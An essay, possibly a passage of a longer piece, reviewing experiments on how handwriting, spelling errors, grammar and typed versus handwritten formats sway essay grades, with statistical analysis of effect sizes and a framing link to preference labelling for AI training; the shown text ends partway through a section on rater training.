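# How presentation sways expert judgment in peer review, grading, grant panels and wine tasting, and what carries over to preference labelling

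## What a presentation effect is and how experiments isolate it

People who judge work see its form as well as its content. A teacher marking a history essay sees the handwriting, a referee sees the prose and often the author's name, and a wine judge sees the wine's colour. A presentation effect is a change in a work's score that comes from its form or label while the content stays the same. The questions are how much scores differ when two raters (people who score work) see the same content in different forms, and whether anyone can eliminate the difference.

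Education researchers have studied presentation effects longest, and they use the term narrowly. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011), a review of experiments going back to the 1920s, applies it to handwriting, spelling, grammar and the difference between handwritten and printed text. The same reasoning extends to typefaces, language editing, university affiliations and bottle labels.

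The idea of a presentation effect also applies to preference labels, which are records that a person or an AI system judged one AI answer better than another. Developers train models on these labels, so if labellers reward an answer's form for its own sake, the models learn to produce that form. The older research on teachers, referees and wine judges may offer ways to prevent this.

### One work in two versions

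In the standard experiment, a researcher takes one piece of work, makes a second version that differs only in form, and randomly assigns each rater to just one of the two. Random assignment spreads harsh and lenient raters across the versions. Showing each rater only one version stops them from remembering an earlier score or working out what the study is about. Any difference in average scores beyond what chance would produce comes from the form.

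*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) is a good modern example. The researchers collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand and had professional editors rewrite them for clarity. Thirty economists then each judged five originals and the edited versions of five other papers. The researchers chose each economist's papers at random within broad subject areas and shuffled their order. None of the economists knew that any papers had been edited, and only six guessed at the end that the study was about writing. Because every paper was judged in both versions, and every economist judged both originals and edited papers, the researchers could control for each paper's general quality and each economist's general severity (using paper and rater fixed effects).

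Feld and colleagues state openly that their design assumes the editing leaves a paper's content unchanged and improves its form. To support the first assumption, they relied on the editors' lack of training in economics and on checks by the students and themselves. This is reasonable, but editing can change how much readers learn from a paper even when its content stays the same. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on a paper, and in that time they may well learn more of what it contains if an editor has made the main result easier to find in the introduction. To check the second assumption, Feld and colleagues recruited 18 writing experts to rate the versions.

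Older studies often used less rigorous designs. In a 1927 experiment that Graham and colleagues describe, the same teachers scored the same compositions twice, with the handwriting switched the second time. The two scorings were two months apart so that the teachers would forget the compositions. Fewer than a third of the studies in the review were true experiments with clear random assignment, and many of the others did not report how raters were assigned to a version. This seems to have mattered little, since the average effect was about the same in the true experiments as in the rest.

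How widely a result applies also depends on how many scorers and papers the study used. Most of the handwriting experiments used about two papers and between 32 and 225 scorers, while the comparisons of handwritten with printed text used 32 to 80 papers and as few as four scorers. A result from 200 teachers and two essays is good evidence about teachers but rather weak evidence about essays, since those two may have been unusual.

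### Why a correlation is not enough

It would be much cheaper to collect scores that already exist and check whether well-presented work does better. A small model shows what goes wrong:

score = quality + b × presentation + error

Here *presentation* is 1 for a neat page and 0 for an untidy one, and the presentation effect, b, is the number of points that neatness adds when quality stays fixed.

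Suppose half of all students are careful and write essays worth 75 points, while the other half are careless and write essays worth 65. Of the careful students, 80 percent hand in neat pages; of the careless ones, 20 percent do. Let the true b be 3 points. The neat pile then has an average quality of 73 and the untidy pile an average of 67, because careful students dominate the first and careless students the second. Add the 3 points for neatness and the neat pile scores 76 against 67. Anyone comparing the piles would report an effect of 9 points, three times the real one. In general the comparison yields

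b + Cov(quality, presentation) / Var(presentation)

where the covariance measures how far quality and presentation rise and fall together. Random assignment of versions sets that covariance to zero, on average. When the same essay appears in both forms, quality cancels out altogether, and the difference between its two scores is b plus error.

Adjusting for quality statistically would help only with a measure of quality that didn't come from raters who saw the presentation, and such measures are rare. The extra term can also be negative, for instance if authors with strong results feel less need to polish their writing. This may partly explain the mixed results that Feld and colleagues note in correlational studies, some of which found that better-written papers have more impact, some similar impact and some less.

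The term can even change sign over time. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and scored their linguistic complexity based on sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without the help of a language model, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of such help. A simple explanation is that complex prose used to come mostly from people with something to report, and now anyone can produce it. This explanation doesn't require referees' taste in prose to differ between the two groups of papers.

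### How big is the effect?

Raters use different scales, so a raw difference in points does not travel well between studies. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores around their average. The result is the effect size, which Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, defines as:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) / SD

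If essays average 70 points when copied neatly and 62 when copied untidily, with an SD of 10, the effect is 8 / 10, or 0.8 SD. About 21 percent of the neat copies would score below 62 if scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A typical essay, at the 50th percentile when neat, therefore falls to about the 21st when untidy. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing education research, uses the same conversion for its improvement index.

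Coe also converts effect sizes into the probability that a random score from the better group exceeds one from the other group. This measure suits preference labels because they come from comparing pairs. The probability is 71 percent at 0.8 SD and 56 percent at 0.2 SD.

Many researchers follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues (2012), in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, compare this to judging a child's height against that of all vertebrates. They point out that 0.25 SD is a large effect for an intervention measured by standardized school tests. The importance of a presentation effect depends on the decision the score is used to make. If a panel funds the top fifth of proposals and scores are normally distributed, a formatting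 penalty of 0.8 SD cuts an otherwise average applicant's chance from 20 percent to about 5 percent. A "small" penalty of 0.2 SD still cuts it to about 15 percent, a reduction of a quarter.

The percentile figures depend on which spread the SD measures. When 200 teachers score one essay, the SD measures how much they disagree about it, but when six teachers score 60 essays, it mostly measures how much the essays differ. If the teachers' disagreement has an SD of 10 and a normal class's essays have an SD of 16, the same 8 points equal 0.8 of the first SD but only 0.5 of the second, and the essay drops to the 31st percentile of the class instead of the 21st. Reviews that pool both kinds of study, as Graham and colleagues do, put different quantities on one scale.

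An effect size also applies only to the specific conditions compared. The spelling experiments compared clean essays with essays in which at least 3 percent of words were misspelled, and none included essays with an error rate of 1 percent. They can therefore show that spelling matters, but not the error rate at which it starts to matter.

### Why form moves the score

One explanation is processing fluency, which Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, define as the experienced ease with which a person performs a mental operation. A legible essay is easy to read, and that ease feels good, or at least signals that all is well. Because the teacher has this feeling while thinking about the essay, they attribute it to the content instead of the handwriting. Prose that is easy to understand can have a similar effect. In a 2006 study that they cite, readers thought authors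 less intelligent when their prose was more complex. In Kusumegi's human-written papers, complexity went with success, but that result is a correlation, whereas the 2006 study was an experiment. In at least some experiments, people could discount the feeling of ease when someone warned them about it.

In the halo effect, a general impression of a person or a work spreads to judgments of its separate qualities. The effect is older and does not depend on ease. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found the instructor's looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. To rule out that the instructor had simply smiled more, the researchers showed both films to other students with the sound off,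 and the difference almost disappeared.

Most of the students denied that their liking had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold instructor tended to believe the reverse, that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the person. This is a problem for anyone hoping to correct presentation effects by asking raters when form has swayed them.

Labels can also act through expectation. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try It, You'll Like It*, offered pub customers ordinary beer and a version with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some customers never learned about the vinegar, some learned before tasting, and some learned just after tasting but before stating a preference. Knowing about the vinegar significantly reduced preference for that beer only when people learned before tasting. If they had simply counted the vinegar as a drawback, the timing should have made no difference,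 so the information seems to have changed the tasting itself. Williams, in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, asks whether an expectation alters perception directly or indirectly, for example through attention. The indirect route seems quite plausible for a referee, since someone who expects a weak paper may go looking for errors.

The obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding a cue, such as an author's name or a bottle's label, from the rater. It works best on cues that can be separated from the content. An office can remove a name from a proposal in seconds and pay to have a handwritten essay typed, but it cannot hide a paper's prose from the reviewer who has to read it.

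### When form is fair evidence

Raters who respond to presentation are sometimes being sensible. In the example of the careful and careless students, a teacher who has only glanced at an essay should guess that it is worth 73 if the page is neat and 67 if it is untidy. The 6-point gap is justified because neatness goes with care in that class. If an experiment then assigns neatness at random and the teacher keeps grading the same way, the researcher will record a presentation effect of 6 points, even though the habit was accurate outside the experiment. The experiment measures how much presentation changes the score, but doesn't establish whether it should.

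Once the teacher has read the essay thoroughly, its neatness provides no further evidence about its content, and any extra points for neatness are bias. Judging essays by neatness also penalizes the one in five careful students whose pages are untidy, which is a good reason to keep it out of an examination even if neatness predicts quality well on average.

Whether presentation is a source of bias or legitimate evidence depends on what the score is for. Feld and colleagues doubt that referees should ignore writing even if they could, because a clear paper is more useful to its readers. That seems right for a research paper, but not for a history exam meant to test what a student knows. Raters often decide for themselves which features should count, though the examiners who set the test might disagree with them. The 53 teachers studied by Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations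 in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, let the features they considered pertinent and fair affect their grades and overlooked the ones they considered irrelevant.

Good presentation is evidence of care only while it takes care to produce. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at a click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a letter's fit to the job and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 percent. Employers with recent hiring experience adjusted most. Employers sensibly gave less weight to a cue that had become easy to produce, but the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 percent. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science, where editors who can no longer treat good prose as a sign of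 quality may rely more on the author's name and university.

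## Handwriting, spelling and grammar in essay grading

James (1927) had teachers score the same compositions twice, two months apart, with the handwriting switched the second time. According to Graham and colleagues, James used four average compositions by high-school seniors, two of them neat at first and two untidy, and legible handwriting added 9 points. Ten points separate a C from a B in many American schools, so a neater copy could raise a paper's grade from C to B, as a hypothetical student hopes at the start of James's paper.

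Swapping the handwriting in both directions keeps a change in the teachers' harshness between scorings from distorting the estimate. Suppose legibility adds b points and the teachers became harsher by s points over the two months. A composition that went from neat to untidy would lose b + s points, while one that went from untidy to neat would gain b − s. Averaging the loss and the gain gives b, so the extra harshness cancels out. Memory is harder to correct for. A teacher who recognized a composition might have stuck to the earlier score, in which case 9 points is an underestimate.

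### The pooled estimates

Graham and colleagues searched the literature in 2010, screened nearly 7,000 titles and abstracts, and selected 17 papers. They included only experiments available in English, on writing by students from first grade to college, for which they could calculate an effect size. In all but one of the studies of handwriting, spelling and grammar, teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors scored different versions of the same text. James's experiment is not among the 17 papers, so it counts as separate evidence.

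The averages below show how far the flawed version scored below the better one.

| Flaw | Effects pooled | Average (SD) | 95% interval | I² | True experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, all writers | 9 | −0.76 | −1.05 to −0.50 | 81% | 1 |
| Poor handwriting, school-age writers | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 | 69% | 1 |
| Poor handwriting, college writers | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 | 42% | 0 |
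| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 11% | 3 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 | 4% | 4 |

The estimate that poor handwriting lowers essay scores by a full standard deviation applies only to school-age writers. For college writers, the estimated effect is well under half as large, and its interval almost reaches zero.

Graham and colleagues translate the school-age estimate into a fall from the 50th percentile to between the 22nd and the 10th. These percentiles are not class ranks, because most of the experiments used only about two compositions, so the standard deviation mainly reflects disagreement among raters. In a class whose essays differ more than its graders do, the fall in rank would be smaller.

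### Doubts about the handwriting average

The column headed I² gives the share of the variation among results that goes beyond chance. It comes from a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the average, giving more weight to precise results. If only chance separated nine results, Q should be about 8. For handwriting it was 41.6, so

I² = (41.6 − 8) / 41.6 = 81 percent.

Individual results ranged from −1.30 in one of two experiments that Sheppard published in 1929 to +0.07 in a 1979 experiment by Chase. With so much real variation between studies, the average of −0.76 is a poor guide to the effect in any particular classroom.

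The writer's age seems to explain some of this variation, since the difference in penalty between school-age and college writing is statistically significant. Graham and colleagues suggest that graders may expect college students to write less legibly and so penalise them less for it. But the raters also differed. Four of the five school-age experiments used practising teachers and found penalties of 0.94 to 1.30 SD, while the fifth used trainee teachers and found a penalty of 0.38 SD. Three of the four college experiments also used trainees. When the nine results are grouped by type of rater instead of age of writer, the simple averages are about 1.0 SD for practising teachers and 0.37 SD for trainees. Because the writer's age and the rater's experience overlap in these experiments, either could explain the difference. If experience does, it increased the penalty.

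The lack of random assignment is also more worrying for handwriting than for the other flaws. When the review pooled all kinds of presentation, true experiments found about the same average effect as the other studies. But the only true experiment on handwriting, by Marshall and Powers in 1969, found a penalty of 0.38 SD, half the handwriting average.

Several studies also compared handwriting of very different quality. Sheppard used samples that scored 30 and 90 on a 100-point penmanship scale, and a 1968 study by Chase used 23 and 88. Two students picked at random from a class would usually differ by less than that. Klein and Taub, who found one of the largest effects, used different essays in the two conditions. A student with good handwriting copied two essays, and a student with poor handwriting copied two others. Impartial experts had given all four essays a grade of 80 percent, but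 any remaining difference in quality would have been counted as an effect of handwriting.

A much larger experiment in China avoids the problem of having only two compositions. Xu and Gong (2017), in *Statistical discrimination, Halo Effect, Cognitive Fluency and Measurement Error*, took 800 representative essays from a ninth-grade exam in the prefecture of Nantong and randomly created several handwritten versions of each. One extra point on the exam's 0-to-5 handwriting scale raised the content score by 2.2 to 2.7 points out of 60, or 0.4 to 0.5 SD. If the effect is equally strong along the whole scale, a page two points better would gain 0.8 to 1 SD, close to the older school-age estimate. I trust this result more than the pooled average, although it comes from a conference poster and one exam.

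Xu and Gong also estimate that handwriting accounts for about a fifth of the variance in writing scores and 15 percent of the gender difference. In their data, poor handwriting correlated with good mathematics and creativity, so the penalty probably denies some able students places they deserve.

### Spelling and grammar

The evidence on errors is more consistent, and more of it comes from true experiments. Errors lowered scores even when researchers told raters to judge only the content. They gave that instruction in three of the five grammar experiments, and essays with 10 to 18 grammar errors still lost between 0.48 and 1.00 SD.

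Poor handwriting has the largest pooled average effect on grades, but that ranking depends on how severe the researchers made each flaw. When Marshall and Powers tested all three flaws with the same 70 trainee teachers, poor handwriting lowered grades by 0.38 SD, spelling errors by 0.32 SD, and 18 grammar errors by 1.00 SD.

The spelling studies don't establish how much each additional error lowers a grade, because the essays and raters differed between studies. An essay with 3 percent of its words misspelled lost 0.59 SD, while essays with 5 percent misspelled lost 0.50 SD in one experiment and 0.32 SD in another. Chase's 1968 study found no penalty at 13 percent (+0.03 SD), but its essay was the only one by a college student.

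An essay with both untidy handwriting and errors may not receive both penalties in full. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) summarizes a 1972 experiment in which history teachers judged the content of essays. Errors lowered the grades of typed essays but had no systematic effect on handwritten ones. Perhaps the teachers noticed fewer errors in handwriting. If so, a student who writes untidily and spells badly loses less than the sum of the two average penalties.

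Two experiments with professional examiners found that language errors had little effect. In Bramley's *The effect of manipulating features of examinees scripts on their perceived quality* (2009), six expert judges ranked chemistry scripts, and changing the quality of the written English made little difference. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, ran a similar experiment with ten experienced examiners and a physical education exam for 16-year-olds, in which spelling and grammar earned no marks. Volunteers copied out ten scripts twice, once faithfully and once with the errors corrected. Each examiner saw only one version of each script and ranked scripts in packs of four. Correcting the errors raised a script's mark by about 1.25 out of 60, which was not statistically significant.

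Chambers and Cunningham go too far when they treat these results, along with an earlier study, as strong evidence that errors do not affect such rankings. With only ten scripts, their standard error implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −2 to +5 marks, so a penalty of several marks remains possible.

### Why an illegible essay loses marks

Students with poor handwriting lose some marks simply because examiners can't give credit for an answer they can't read. One of Chambers and Cunningham's examiners, thinking aloud, could only guess that a word was "hamstrings". Sheppard suggested in 1929 that some graders give up on an untidy paper partway through and mark it low, while others hardly read it and award whatever they think the student deserves.

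Processing fluency is meant to explain the remaining cases, where a grader reads every word and still thinks less of the essay. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, tested this with 132 students at a German university, in a pre-test and two experiments. The students evaluated several essays that varied in quality. For each essay, one group saw a highly legible version and the other a less legible one, and the groups swapped from essay to essay.

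Legible versions scored higher in both experiments. The researchers also checked whether readers were guessing the writer's gender from the handwriting and grading accordingly, but this did not seem to explain the result. They conclude that ease of reading affects judgments of both the content and the writer's ability. This conclusion depends partly on ruling out other explanations. The raters were also students, who may have less practice than teachers at reading bad handwriting.

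A warning can lead people to discount the feeling of ease, but Reber and Greifeneder point out that it is hard to judge how much to correct for a bias. Suppose illegibility lowers one essay's grade by five marks and another's by one. A teacher who adds three marks to every untidy essay will leave the first essay two marks too low and the second two marks too high. Chambers and Cunningham have the same worry about training examiners to watch for handwriting, and recommend testing such training before anyone relies on it.

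Raters' own handwriting may matter too. In a 1972 experiment by Huck and Bounds, raters with neat handwriting gave neat essays higher grades, while raters with messy handwriting showed no preference. Fluency could explain this if people with messy handwriting find messy pages easier to read. In an experiment with 422 people, Mangas Afonso, Keizer and colleagues (2024) found that people favour handwriting that resembles their own. If so, raters with messy handwriting should prefer messy essays, which Huck and Bounds did not find. But they had only 34 raters, split into two groups, and could easily have missed a modest preference.

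### What the rater already believes about the writer

Chase's 1979 experiment found almost no average effect of handwriting. As Wolfe and colleagues describe it, Chase told raters about the past achievement of hypothetical students, then had them score essays with identical content in different handwriting. Raters with high expectations graded more generously than raters with low expectations, and the gap was wide when the handwriting was poor and narrower when it was legible.

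This makes sense if raters combine what they read with what they expect, and rely more on expectation when reading is difficult:

score = w × (quality as read) + (1 − w) × (expected quality)

Here w is the weight the rater gives to the page. Suppose an essay is worth 70 points, and one rater expects 80 and another expects 60. If the essay is legible and w is 0.9, they give it 71 and 69. If it is barely legible and w drops to 0.6, they give it 74 and 66. The gap between the raters grows from 2 points to 8, but the average stays at 70, so an experiment that averaged over the two raters would find no handwriting effect. Something like this may explain Chase's +0.07. A near-zero average therefore doesn't show that handwriting is harmless, because poor handwriting can help students with good reputations and hurt those with bad ones.

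Other beliefs about the writer may interact with handwriting in the same way. Bull and Stevens (1979) found that, for female writers, the effect of handwriting depended on how attractive the writer was. In *Grading up* (Mitchell and Leskovansky, 2020), people graded neatly and messily written essays under male, female and ambiguous names, and the study found an interaction between gender and perceived handwriting.

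Graham and colleagues recommend hiding the writer's name to counter this bias. This should help most with the least legible essays, where raters rely on their expectations of the writer. But handwriting also reveals information about the writer. In a study by the Associated Examining Board, an English exam board, examiners guessed the writer's sex from the handwriting in 70 percent of cases, according to Tes' *Exam board study finds chance of ethnic bias*. A teacher who marks the same class every week will often recognize whose essay it is.

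### Examiners, mark schemes and rubrics

Handwriting may sway professional examiners much less than it swayed the teachers in the older experiments. The education magazine Tes quotes a 2005 review by Meadows and Billington, who found many studies that showed a handwriting bias, but also more recent studies of formal exam marking that showed none. They concluded that, on balance, handwriting and presentation do not bias experienced examiners.

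Some of the evidence that handwriting doesn't affect grades is weaker than it looks. In the AEB's experiments, 24 examiners each marked 30 scripts in English literature or chemistry. The content was the same for every examiner, but each script came in four versions, which combined a male or female name with typically male or female handwriting. Chambers and Cunningham cite Baird (1998), apparently the published account of these experiments, as finding no effect of handwriting on grades. Boys' handwriting tends to be untidier than girls', but the difference is surely smaller than that between a legible page and one an examiner struggles to read. *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in L2 writing assessment*, a University of Illinois thesis on second-language essays, compared neat with messy handwriting and also found no effect, but it used only four raters and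 forty essays.

Chambers and Cunningham's own experiment suggests the opposite. They had volunteers copy ten hard-to-read scripts in clearer handwriting. The clearer versions gained about 4.65 marks out of 60, mostly among the weaker scripts. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Chambers and Cunningham report an effect size of 0.70, but they divide by the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions. Dividing by the spread of the scores, following the definition used for the other experiments, gives about 0.40, which is still close to the average for college writers in the older research.

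These examiners were as experienced as those in the studies that found no effect, but they ranked whole scripts by overall quality instead of using the normal mark scheme, which lists what earns credit in each answer. The difference showed in another part of the experiment, where the researchers replaced wrong answers with blanks. Both earn zero under a mark scheme, yet the scripts with blanks ranked about 5 marks lower. One examiner also remarked that prejudice about handwriting was less obvious when marking every candidate's first answer, then every candidate's second, than when reading a whole paper at once.

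It is unclear whether using a mark scheme reduces the influence of handwriting on examiners. Chambers and Cunningham also cite a 2012 study by Suto and Novaković, who found that handwriting had no great influence on any of three ways of judging scripts, including paired comparison and ranking. To isolate the mark scheme's effect, someone would have to give the same recopied scripts to similar examiners and randomly assign only some of them a mark scheme.

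More often, teachers grade essays with a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. The evidence on whether rubrics reduce presentation effects is rather discouraging. In a 2004 experiment by Russell and Tao, eight teachers spent three hours learning to apply a specific rubric to essays from a state writing test, but they still scored essays with the students' spelling errors 0.32 SD below corrected versions. Ordinary scoring training did not eliminate presentation effects in any of the studies that Graham and colleagues reviewed, though extra training about the effects eliminated them in one. The only grammar experiment with trained raters found the smallest penalty, 0.24 SD, but it was also the only one with college essays, so the training may not be the reason.

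Raters who deduct points for bad grammar are sometimes following the rubric. Wolfe and colleagues, for example, used one that covered ideas, organization, voice and control of mechanics, which raters combined into a single score from 1 to 6. Nobody can tell from such a score whether grammatical errors also lowered the rater's opinion of the ideas.

Scoring handwriting separately may not stop it from influencing the content score. The Nantong exam has a separate handwriting score, but in Xu and Gong's experiment better handwriting still raised the content score. If their graders followed the exam's usual rules, they rewarded neatness twice, once in each score. Xu and Gong recommend that schools introduce typing in exams as early as possible.

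## The same essays handwritten and typed

Donald Powers and three colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, found that the same essays scored higher handwritten than typed. ETS was preparing to offer a test for prospective teachers both on paper and on computer, and they had expected the typed essays to score higher because graders might mark down untidy handwriting.

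In the experiment described by Education Week (1994), thirty-two students each wrote one essay by hand and another on a computer. Professional typists typed the handwritten essays without correcting errors, and copyists wrote out the computer essays by hand. Trained readers who did not know the study's purpose scored all the versions. The handwritten essays scored significantly lower when typed, and the computer essays scored slightly higher when handwritten.

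In a 1990 study at a California college, which Wolfe and colleagues summarize, typed copies of 300 handwritten placement essays scored 0.3 points below the originals on a six-point scale. The readers preferred the handwritten essays even though they found them harder to read.

### The size of the gap

Graham and colleagues pooled seven comparisons from five papers, and typed copies scored lower in every one. The average gap was 0.48 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.64. Because these studies used many essays and few scorers, the gap can be converted fairly well into class rank. An average essay would fall to about the 32nd percentile if its author typed it and everyone else wrote by hand.

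The true average is probably smaller. Four of the seven comparisons come from two papers on Massachusetts schoolchildren, Russell and Tao's (2004) *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* and its sequel, Russell and Tao's (2004) *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*. Those four average 0.62 SD, while the other three average 0.34 SD. The gaps were smallest in the only two true experiments, at 0.24 and 0.27 SD.

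Even the 0.27 is doubtful. It comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who had tenth-graders' essays copied in both directions, and it reflects only half of their data. On a six-point scale, handwritten essays fell from 3.50 to 3.27 when typed, but typed essays also fell, from 4.10 to 3.83, when handwritten. Suppose handwriting adds h points and copying costs c points in either direction. Then

h + c = 0.23

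c − h = 0.27

so c is 0.25 and h is −0.02. Copying lowered the scores, and handwriting made practically no difference. When Wolfe and colleagues looked for reasons, they found that the copyists had added about two errors to each paper and that the copies looked shorter than the originals.

All seven comparisons set typed copies against handwritten originals, so a copying penalty could inflate the difference in any of them. The results from Powers's team look like a mixture of this penalty and an advantage for handwriting. If handwriting raises scores by h and copying lowers them by c, typed copies of handwritten essays lose h + c, while handwritten copies of typed essays gain only h − c. This fits the team's results, which show a clear loss for the typed copies and a slight gain for the handwritten ones.

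Russell and Tao copied the essays more carefully, so copying mistakes can hardly explain the score gaps they found between the handwritten and typed versions. They compared each typed copy with its original word by word, and a second person repeated the comparison. A further check of ten essays found three errors in 3,524 words.

### Sixty essays in four formats

Russell and Tao's second paper is the most informative of these studies. They took 60 essays that eighth-graders handwrote in answer to a question from the Massachusetts state test, and made three typed versions of each: one in Times New Roman, one in Lucida Handwriting (a font that imitates cursive), and one in Times New Roman with the spelling corrected.

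Eight raters, nearly all of them teachers, worked in pairs. The first pair scored essays 1 to 15 in handwriting, the second scored the same essays in type, the third in the script font and the fourth with corrected spelling. The formats then rotated among the pairs for each later set of 15 essays. Every pair scored 15 essays in each format and no rater saw the same essay twice, so a harsh pair would have lowered all four averages equally.

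Each rater gave up to 6 points for topic development and up to 4 for English conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The scores in the table are the sum of both raters' scores, so the maximum is 20. The last two columns show how often the two raters gave an essay the same score, or scores no more than one point apart. The scores in the bottom two rows come from four other raters, who had extra training.

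| Version | Topic | Conventions | Total | Same total | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 | 47% | 77% |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 | 33% | 71% |
| Typed in script font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 | 55% | 81% |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 | 50% | 86% |
| Handwritten, extra training | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 | 27% | 84% |
| Typed, extra training | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 | 30% | 81% |

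Essays scored 1.28 points (0.47 SD) lower when typed than when handwritten. The score for topic development fell at least as much as the score for conventions (0.48 SD against 0.38), so the raters were not simply taking marks off for mistakes in conventions.

Russell and Tao's conclusion that visible spelling errors account for only a fraction of the gap at best seems too strong. Correcting the spelling recovered 0.81 of the 1.28 points, nearly two thirds, although the estimate is so imprecise that the real gain could be zero. The correction also removed misspellings that raters would have noticed in handwriting, so the gain overstates the role of visibility. In the separate scores, correcting the spelling closed the whole gap in conventions but recovered only 0.34 of the 0.82 points lost on topic development, so something besides spelling probably made the ideas look worse in type.

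### Errors, expectations and sympathy

Russell and Tao interviewed all 18 raters after the first of their two studies, and all of them said typed essays were easier to read. If ease of reading had been the main influence on scores, the typed copies would have scored higher than the handwritten ones.

None of the raters initially reported using different standards for the two formats. After Russell and Tao told them about the effect, they offered several explanations. Fourteen had noticed many more mechanical errors in the typed essays. Nearly all said that their own students draft on paper and type the final version, so they tend to think of typed work as finished. Five had to keep reminding themselves that these essays weren't finished. Four felt more connected to the writer when they saw the handwriting, and one of these said crossings-out gave the sense that the students "really tried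 hard".

The students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's cold instructor also explained their ratings, but their explanations were wrong. People who didn't notice a bias may not know what caused it, so the raters' explanations need to be tested separately.

The best-supported explanation for the lower scores of typed essays is that their errors are easier to see. Russell and Tao asked two readers to mark every mistake they saw in 30 essays, half of them handwritten and half typed, and then swapped the formats between the readers. The readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors in a typed essay and 4.7 in the same essay handwritten. They also found four times as many confusing passages in the typed versions. The 1972 experiment with history teachers supports the same explanation, because errors lowered the grades of typed essays but not of handwritten ones. According to Wolfe and colleagues,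 typed essays without errors got higher grades in that experiment than the handwritten ones.

Brown (2003), in *Legibility and the rating of second language writing*, compared handwritten and typed versions of essays from IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad. According to an article by Stuart Shaw in Cambridge ESOL's *Research Notes*, the handwritten versions scored higher, and the worse the handwriting, the larger their advantage. This fits the idea that handwriting protects writers by hiding their errors, but it is the opposite of what the older legibility experiments would suggest. Shaw's explanation is that examiners of second-language writing concentrate on grammar and vocabulary, so handwriting that distracts from mistakes helps language learners more than native speakers.

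Brown's result has other possible explanations. The examiners talked through their marking, and as the handwriting got worse they complained about it more but gave higher marks, so they may have been overcompensating. Untidy writers may also make more mistakes, which would lose them more marks in type no matter how well the examiners could read the originals.

Other findings fit less well. In the University of Illinois thesis *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in l2 writing assessment*, typed copies scored lower than handwritten essays whether or not the original was legible. But the study was so small that it could easily have missed a difference between legible and illegible originals.

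In a larger experiment, Sweedler-Brown (1991) had 28 trained scorers read 61 college essays. Lestari (2024) reports in *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* that the gap was significant among essays that had scored well in handwriting but not among those that had scored badly. Weak essays usually contain more errors, so if errors explained the gap, it should be larger among weak essays.

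But regression to the mean could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose typing lowers every essay's score by 0.3 points. Some of the essays that scored well in handwriting had a generous reader, so the high scorers as a group were rated perhaps 0.2 points too high on average. That luck does not carry over to the typed copies, so these essays appear to lose 0.5 points. The low scorers were rated too low by the same amount, so they appear to lose only 0.1. Unless Sweedler-Brown sorted the essays by something other than their handwritten scores, the result is weak evidence against any of the explanations.

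The evidence for sympathy is weaker. Wolfe and colleagues asked four readers to think aloud, and the readers commented more on the writer's personal voice when an essay was handwritten. But the handwritten and typed essays had different authors, and each reader judged only three. Crossings-out can't be essential, because in the Illinois thesis handwritten copies scored higher than the handwritten originals, and a copyist has no reason to reproduce the writer's corrections.

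None of these studies tested expectations directly. A researcher could easily do so by telling half the raters that the typed essays were first drafts written under time pressure, telling the other half nothing, and checking whether the gap is smaller in the first group.

### Does double spacing help?

Typed essays take up less of the page, and Powers's team suspected that readers thought they were shorter. In a follow-up, the team double-spaced the typed versions, and the gap shrank by about a quarter. Russell and Tao also tried double spacing in their first study, with larger type as well, and found no consistent benefit.

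| Grade | Essays | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 60 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The tenth-graders' essays appear to have scored almost a point lower when double-spaced, but the difference between the two typed formats was not statistically significant in any grade. Powers's team changed the readers' training at the same time as the spacing, so the training may account for the whole improvement. There is no good evidence that spacing matters much in either direction.

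### Training raters about the effect

Ordinary training in how to apply the scoring criteria does not remove the preference for handwriting. Six of the seven pooled comparisons used raters with such training, and typed copies scored lower in all six. In their second paper, Russell and Tao tested training aimed at the effect itself. Four raters went through the same three hours of scoring practice as the other eight and then did the following:

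1. They reviewed earlier research on handwritten and typed essays.
2. They compared essays in both formats, looking at how long each version seemed and how visible its errors were.
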